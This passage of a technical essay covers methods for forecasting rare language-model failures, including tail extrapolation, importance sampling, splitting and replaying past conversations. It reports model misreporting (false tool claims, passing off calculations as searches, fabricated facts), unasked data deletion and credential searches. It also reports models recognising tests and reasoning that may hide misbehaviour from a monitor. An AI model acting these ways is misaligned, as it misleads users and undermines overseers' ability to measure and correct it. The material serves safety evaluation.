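| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the last column even if every reply were harmless. The judge seems to be more accurate than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B's replies, because that model's 17.9% would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 2 in 100,000 even if every flag were wrong.

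The probability of a harmful reply also depends on how a request is worded. It often changed by several orders of magnitude when Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the next customer asks for the same thing in different words.

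### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A test without failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more requests. They call p(x) the elicitation probability of a request, and their method has four steps:

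1. Measure p(x) for each request in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one request in n should reach, where n is the number of requests expected after release.

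The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, which makes the line approximately straight.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest single request reaches 10⁻³. Under this method, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 3/4. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have an exponent of −2.25, or a probability of 0.6%. For 100,000 requests the exponent should be about −1.69, or 2%, and for a million about −1.27, or 5%. So among a million requests, the developer can expect one with about a 1 in 20 chance of causing the failure, although no request in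 the test had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the version of each from before safety training. In most of these experiments, p(x) was the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but doesn't count other answers that give the same information.

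The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

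The advantage was larger for forecasts of how many requests would exceed a given risk, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each request and looked for useful instructions in any wording. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

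A high total risk doesn't require any single risky request. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ)),

which is 63% for a million requests that each fail one time in a million. For forecasts of this total from 1,000 requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. The experiments guaranteed this by drawing both sets from the same pool, but after release, attackers learn which requests work and customers find new uses for the model. The forecasts also went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. The researchers think the line would extend to billions of requests, but nobody has checked. The line also depends on only ten scores, so another sample of the same size could give a noticeably different one.

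### Sampling where failures are likely

Extrapolation isn't needed if the developer can make failures appear more often in the test and then correct for having done so. Suppose that a chat assistant fails in one conversation in a million, and that 90% of the failures occur in 1% of traffic, such as conversations about medicine doses. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average. The same number drawn only from the risky 1% would contain about 9, because the failure rate there is 90 per million. The developer then multiplies by that slice's share of traffic:

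0.01 × 9/100,000 = 0.9 per million.

This is importance sampling, which uses the inverse-probability weights described earlier. Finding nine failures with a random sample would take about 9 million conversations, 90 times as many. But the estimate is a tenth too low because the developer never checked the other 99% of traffic, which contains the remaining failures.

A sample from the risky slice gives a good estimate of how many failures happen in that slice, but the developer still needs a reason to believe that few happen elsewhere. If it also draws 100,000 conversations from the rest of the traffic, it will almost certainly find no failures, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 30 failures per million there, which is 30 times the rate in traffic as a whole.

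The developer draws cases from a distribution Q that favours failures, called the proposal, instead of the real distribution P, and weights each failure x by P(x)/Q(x). The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every failure that P can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that this condition isn't enough in practice.

Suppose the coding assistant deletes a customer's files by running the wrong command in 6 of every 10 million sessions and by misreading a folder name in 4 of every 10 million, for a total rate of one in a million. The developer finds a proposal that produces the wrong command in 30% of sessions but the misread folder in only one in 100 million. In 1,000 sessions, the developer would see about 300 failures, all of the first kind and all with the same tiny weight. The estimate would be about 0.6 per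 million, which would look very precise but leave out the second kind of failure.

The estimate is still correct on average, but only because about one such test in 100,000 would contain a misread folder, and that failure, with a weight of 40, would raise the estimate to 4%. Every other test would miss 40% of the problem with no sign of an error. Drawing a tenth of the sessions from the real distribution would cap the weights at 10 and prevent estimates that are far too high, but the developer would still almost never see a misread folder.

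### Learning which inputs fail

Developers often don't know in advance where failures are concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to find out. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

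The program uses the cross-entropy method. It first draws problems at random, then shifts the sampling distribution towards the names and numbers from the problems the model got wrong. It repeats this ten times, mixes in some of the original distribution, and estimates the failure rate with importance weights.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one template, when the model's answer was the majority vote of 16 attempts. With a vote of four, the saving on that template almost disappeared. Majority voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes the model makes reliably on particular problems, which are the ones this method can find. Most of the other savings were between one and five times, and on another template Gemini's failures were so spread out that the method saved hardly anything. Most products give customers the answer from a single attempt, so a developer should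 expect results nearer the lower end.

The method also needs some failures to learn from. If a round of sampling contains none, the proposal doesn't change. Despite the title, which refers to 99.999% accuracy, most of the rates that Kim and colleagues could estimate precisely were well above one failure in 100,000. When a model made no mistakes in a million trials, they could only report an upper limit of 5.3 per million. (The rule of three gives 3 per million, but they used a stricter 99% interval.)

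### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a score measures how close a case is to failure, and one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels. The probability of reaching the last level is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 independent cases at each level, the developer would need 6,000 cases to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million cases for the same precision.

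This ideal case requires the developer to produce, at every level, new cases typical of those that reached it, and to use a score that measures progress towards the failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related method, sequential Monte Carlo, to models whose internal workings the tester can't see. The method sets the levels as it runs and keeps the prompts and replies from each one, so a developer can read examples of increasingly severe behaviour.

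*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested splitting on small models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, came from more than 4 billion random inputs for each of eight distributions.

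Small changes to text can have abrupt effects, so Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Methods that searched actual inputs often found none that triggered the rarest events, and so estimated their probability as zero. Splitting gave nonzero estimates for many of these events. However, some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text, and the method relies on an approximate description of which activations are normal.

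The best method depended on which kind of error mattered most. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, a method that tended to overestimate did better. A developer worried about a catastrophe may prefer that method, but would hold back more safe systems by using it. The experiments compared errors, not sample sizes, so they don't show how many tests splitting would save. Parulekar and Liu also warn against treating the estimates as a safety certificate.

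Weighted ensembles apply a similar idea to a reply while the model is still writing it. Suppose the developer starts 100 replies to the same request, each with a weight of 1%. After a few words, 98 look harmless and 2 look as if they might lead to failure. The developer then continues 50 copies from each group. The group of possible failures still has a total weight of 2%, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.04%. If 5 of them end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%. With 100 ordinary replies, the estimate could only have been a whole-number percentage.

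The original model generates every word, and the weighting makes the estimate correct on average however the developer groups the partial replies, but poor grouping makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that produced toxic stories at a rate of about 12 per million. The best groupings, which used the model's internal activations at first and a toxicity score later, were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient.

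The average estimates from the best groupings were within 5% of the reference rate, but the reference rate itself has a standard error of 28% because only 13 of the roughly one million stories used to calculate it were toxic. Single runs also varied by more than the size of the estimate. On Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests, the method had smaller errors than two alternatives in the three categories reported in most detail, but those failures weren't very rare, occurring in 0.25% to 3.8% of replies.

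Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, which raised the true rate more than sixfold, and reused the stories they had already generated. The best groupings still gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate. Two methods that had targeted the original kind of failure underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because they had rarely produced stories that were toxic only under the wider definition.

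### Sampling from an altered copy

A developer with access to a model's weights can also make an altered copy that fails more often and use it as the proposal. Suppose the copy writes 500 replies to a request, 25 of them harmful, and it was 500 times as likely as the original to write each of those 25. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/500 of a reply, so the estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful reply to that request is (25/500)/500, or 1 in 10,000.

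Angell and colleagues used this method on the five models in the earlier table. Its estimates generally matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also tested it on sycophancy and invented facts with two of the models, where the reduction was larger for rarer behaviour. The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures, because 10,000 direct samples can't measure a probability much below 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests that produced no failures in those samples. The method also needs examples of the failure to build the copy.

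Yang and colleagues estimated much rarer failures. Their method adjusts a copy of the model over hundreds of rounds, making the failure more likely while penalising departures from the original. If the importance weights become too uneven, it increases the penalty. The method needs a measurable quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, but it doesn't need examples of the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, this quantity might be the probability of issuing a delete command.

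They tested it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly by estimating how often a particular token would appear in a short passage. This is very different from an agent deleting a database, but it let them calculate the true probabilities independently, down to about one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computing power than direct sampling, including the computing power needed to adjust the copy.

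For more common events, the adjustment isn't worth the effort. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Small when the event was three given words appearing in order within ten tokens. The estimates had to be within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time.

| Probability of the event | Direct samples needed | Samples needed from the altered copy | Saving in computing power, including adjustment |
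|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times (a loss) |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times (a loss) |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

When the words could appear in any order, the savings were smaller, because the copy had to cover more ways for the event to happen. The estimates are also only modestly accurate. An estimate within a factor of ten would be useful to a developer whose limit is 1,000 times higher than the estimate, but not to one whose estimate is close to its limit.

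Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and Gillman's method, which comes from statistical physics. It makes repeated small changes to a reply, favouring those that move it closer to the rare event. The method worked for moderately rare events but never produced one with a probability below about 1 in 100,000, possibly because small changes rarely lead to a failure that looks nothing like the replies around it.

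### Failures the sampling never reaches

All these estimates apply only to the inputs the researchers chose. Researchers can use the altered copies to estimate how often a model fails on a given request, but not how often customers send that request. If one kind of harmful request gets a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations, it causes one failure in 10 million conversations. The developer therefore needs evidence about both rates. The methods that vary the inputs have the same limitation, because templates for maths problems and random strings of tokens aren't samples of real use.

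As a partial test on new requests, Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 questions. This made the unseen requests easier to predict than a customer's would be.

No amount of reweighting can recover a failure on an input that the sampling could never have produced. Let u be the share of future conversations that are of such a kind, r the failure rate in the conversations the developer can sample, and r′ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

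(1 − u)r + ur′.

Suppose a developer has shown that r is one in 10 million, but 1% of future conversations will use a tool that didn't exist during the test. If the assistant fails in one in 1,000 of those conversations, the overall failure rate is about one in 100,000, roughly 100 times the estimate. The test results provide no evidence about r′, the failure rate in conversations that use the new tool. Without other evidence, the developer can only say that these conversations add between zero and u, which is 1% here, to the overall failure rate.

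To reduce u, the developer has to bring the inputs closer to those that customers will actually send.

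## Replaying past conversations through a new model

Deployment simulation takes its test inputs from customers' past conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared its forecasts of the models' behaviour with their actual behaviour in use.

### The five steps

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
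2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. The developer adds anything new to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and grades the replies. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
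5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations. It checks whether it overlooked any kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the direction it expected, and how close the forecasts were.

Because the graders stay the same, a change in grading can't explain a gap between forecast and outcome. But if a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast could match the outcome while both are half the true rate. The developer still has to correct for the grader's errors, as it did with the coding assistant's 80 flagged sessions.

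### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories, 11 covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly covered misleading behaviour, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background. Williams and colleagues finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they saw the outcomes, but reconstructed the other two sets of forecasts afterwards.

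Nine of the disallowed-content categories allowed a comparison between the simulation and one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did in 7 (54%).

Part of this gap comes from extremism, where no model failed on any of the hard prompts, so the prompts predicted no change all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7. But hard prompts can also predict a change in the wrong direction, because they test the worst requests and most customers send ordinary ones. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate at which the model helped with violent wrongdoing in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, while failures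 on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts, so half of them were off by that factor or less. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation would be about 0.6, similar to the 0.5 assumed earlier for a test of the coding assistant. With the payoffs used there and no other evidence, a developer could release a system if the forecast was no more than about half the limit.

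However, the largest errors were far too big to fit a bell curve. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
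| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But it predicted that calculator hacking, passing off browser calculations as searches, would almost disappear, when in fact it tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. If errors followed the bell curve, this one would be five standard deviations out and should practically never happen. A developer that relied on the typical error would be far too confident about such a category.

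### The preregistered tests

On 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, three hypotheses and the tests they would use, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering comparison later. The hypotheses were that:

- the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than assuming that each stayed the same as the previous model's;
- it would forecast them more accurately than estimates from the hard prompts;
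- no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

Scores on hard prompts don't measure how often a model fails in real use, so the researchers had to convert them into estimated failure rates. For each category, they used the three earlier models to fit a line relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the real rate. Three points are a weak basis for a forecast, so this was not a very demanding baseline.

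They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual number of failures. If a grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. For rare failures, the score of a forecast p minus that of a rival forecast b is approximately

q ln(b/p) + p − b,

where q is the real rate. For calculator hacking, in failures per 100,000 replies, the comparison with the previous model's rate gives 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0 ≈ 56, so assuming no change was much the better forecast. Fabricated facts counted against the simulation by 100, and false claims about tools counted in its favour by 97. Over all 20 categories it finished 65 behind.

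To see whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers reversed the signs of the category differences in every possible combination. The p-value in the table is the share of combinations that favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did. A small p-value is evidence that the simulation is better.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against hard prompts |
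|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The first hypothesis failed at every stage. The second did better, but the way Williams and colleagues reached that result weakens it. They made the simulation more realistic after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes. One had made the hard prompts look less accurate than they were. The other, a transcription error, recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous rate look like a poor predictor. Because they corrected these mistakes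 after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. Only the 6 March forecasts could have informed the release decision, and they didn't clearly beat either rival method.

The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures, so a few categories decided the first test. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have finished 35 ahead. Williams and colleagues also point out that the simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which they regard as the important ones, and in only 3 of the other 9. But the previous rate is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories, and a developer can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

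A developer can combine the two forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the simulated rate and the previous rate in each category. This would have scored better than either forecast alone, beating the previous rates by about 15. The evidence for combining them is weak, because that entire lead comes from false claims about tools. But averaging would have reduced the largest errors, and the previous rates are already available.

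An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The researchers assumed, with little evidence, that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least 10 times. The audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the behaviour was fairly common there. GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misaligned behaviour, so it didn't test the audit further.

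### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because customers' conversations changed after the release. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Write r(X→Y) for the failure rate when model X answers conversations taken from model Y, and r(X) for the real rate of model X. Then

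r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the full error. The first factor on the right compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it measures the change in traffic. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same traffic, so it measures the mismatch between the simulation and the live product. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

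The mismatch between the simulation and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the mismatch must account for at least a factor of 8 in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

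A developer in this position should therefore make the simulation more realistic before collecting more conversations. In 200,000 replies, a failure with a true rate of 35 per 100,000 would appear about 70 times, and chance would shift that count by only about 12%. A larger sample would reduce that 12% error, which is already small compared with a factor of 21.

The new model has no conversations of its own to replay before release, but the developer can replay the current model's conversations through the current model and compare the result with the known rate. For GPT-5.2, the simulation gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, which is a third too low. The uncorrected forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. Scaling it up by 56.0/37.6 gives 54.4, which is much closer to the eventual rate of 63.4. The correction doesn't always help. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would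 have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that group of models, reports a check in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not several of those for misaligned behaviour. To predict changes, OpenAI compared the replay results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the group, with those for GPT-5.5, so that any fault affecting both models equally would cancel out.

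Changes in traffic caused smaller errors, which a developer may be able to reduce by using more recent conversations. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, partly to cover seasonal changes in use. They later found that, for a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in use may not explain all of the variation. Still, the researchers now think the most recent conversations may have been a better choice.

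### Imitating the tools

To replay a coding session safely, a developer has to simulate the files and network services that the agent uses. Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding tool Codex with GPT-5.4, to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same work.

The model playing the tools did poorly by itself, so they gave it four aids:

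- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary faults;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need a network;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Poor judging probably doesn't explain the second result, because GPT-5.4 identified the real ending nearly nine times out of ten when the simulations were unaided. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misaligned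 behaviour were also close to the real ones.

In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it won 42% of the time in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in the simulation of GPT-6 Astra. The drop may be due to a stronger judge. It may also be because the original session helps less when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, since the recorded results no longer match its commands. If so, the simulation may be least realistic in the sessions where the new model behaves most differently, which are the ones that could reveal a new kind of failure.

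### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too favourable. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 of every 10,000 cases but never does when it recognises a test. The measured rate will be 9.5 per 10,000 if it recognises 5% of the cases as tests, and 0.1 per 10,000 if it recognises 99%.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, using conversations produced by GPT-5.2. First, they asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Third, they searched for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, which they call metagaming.

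| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Model mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

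The judge relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column probably overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily think about it while working. The second and third columns are closer to what could affect behaviour, and they still show large differences. For a forecast, the model should take the simulation for a test as often as it does real use, so that any effect on its behaviour is similar in both. The replayed conversations came much closer to this than the conventional tests did, although they contained fewer explicit mentions of tests than real use. In a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one comment attributed this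 difference to tool errors and other surprises, which seem to make models suspicious.

A developer that wants to know how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use should give more weight to replayed conversations than to an artificial test of the same size. Artificial tests are still useful for situations that customers rarely create. A failure in one is informative even if the model detected that it was being tested, but a clean result is then hard to interpret.

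Models can still recognise a replay as a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the lower rate there may partly reflect the models rather than the simulation. OpenAI considers the 42.6% result from the realism test more informative. It also repeated its comparison using only sessions in which neither model mentioned a test, and Astra's advantage over Sol remained. This check can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing it down.

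### Using public conversations instead

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors let researchers publish their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, which ran on the much older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

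Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, only slightly better than chance. An evaluator could use them to separate failures that happen once in 1,000 replies from those that happen once in 50,000, but couldn't reliably tell from them whether a new model is slightly worse than the last.

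Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders rely on it to detect misaligned behaviour. For example, by the study's definition, a model fabricates a fact when it presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. With WildChat conversations, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error across the categories of misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories the test could easily have missed a real effect.

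The comparison covers only chat, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models because it came from ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues ask other AI companies to measure how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models. Until those companies do, an evaluator who applies the method to one of their models won't know how large an error to expect.

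### Later releases

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-5.5, regenerating the last reply in recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content. It never completed the fifth step for those forecasts. OpenAI says that by the time GPT-5.6 was ready, it had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare the old forecasts with GPT-5.5's real behaviour. A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old graders and running them once on the new model's conversations before replacing them.

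For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about as much. OpenAI judged the higher rate acceptable. Some of the predicted changes may be noise, because OpenAI's significance test would flag about one in ten categories even if nothing had changed, and it did not correct for testing many categories at once.

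In simulated coding work inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase, which gives some support to the tool simulation. That support is weaker because some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

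GPT-6 Astra was forecast to seriously misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 past coding tasks from within the company, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, so a developer worried mainly about security would need the count for each type of misbehaviour as well as the total.

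### What a replay leaves out

Comparing the two totals also assumes that the monitor catches misbehaviour equally well in both models. The monitor reads the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Astra also has more control over its reasoning. When told to reason in a particular way, such as avoiding the subject of the question, it complied 61% of the time in reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of serious cases for Sol but only 40% for Astra, the 73 and 34 flags would correspond to about 91 and 85 real cases, and most of the improvement would disappear. The developer therefore has to measure the monitor's accuracy separately for each model. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the reasoning, but subtler misbehaviour,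 such as deliberately doing poor work, would be much harder to identify.

Each simulation also covers only one reply. The candidate model continues a conversation that an older model helped to write, so the test can't show how the candidate's own earlier replies would have changed the conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement. A developer whose limit applies to whole sessions also has to convert the failure rate per reply into a rate per session. A failure in 2 of every 100,000 replies could affect up to 4 in 10,000 sessions of 20 replies each, which would use up most of the coding assistant's limit of 5 in 10,000.

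Replays also can't contain requests that customers haven't thought of yet. The study covered similar models in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy after a large change, such as a new set of tools. Even for existing uses, the forecast covers only the conversations that the company was willing and able to replay. This study excluded temporary chats, as well as the business and attachment traffic mentioned earlier. Very rare failures require the sampling methods described in the previous section, which can also start from replayed conversations.

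Some of these gaps depend on what the developer saved while the old model was in use. OpenAI could simulate only coding sessions whose code state it could recover, and the tool simulation needed the original commands and their results. A developer that keeps only the text of conversations can replay chats but not most of an agent's work.

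## Choosing what to record from live use

Before customers start using the candidate model, a developer has to decide what to record, because a tool call missing from the log can't be replayed and a count of incidents means little without a count of sessions. The developer can collect some of these records before a full release.

### Live data before a full release

Shadow running collects the candidate model's replies to live customer requests, which neither the previous model's logs nor internal use can provide. The developer sends a live request to both the current model and the candidate, shows the customer only the current model's reply, and records the candidate's reply for grading. Unlike with replayed traffic, the requests are new and the candidate runs on the live product's own software. This should avoid many of the differences between simulation and product that caused OpenAI's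 largest forecast errors. The developer pays for two replies instead of one, but can limit the extra cost by shadowing a random 1% of sessions.

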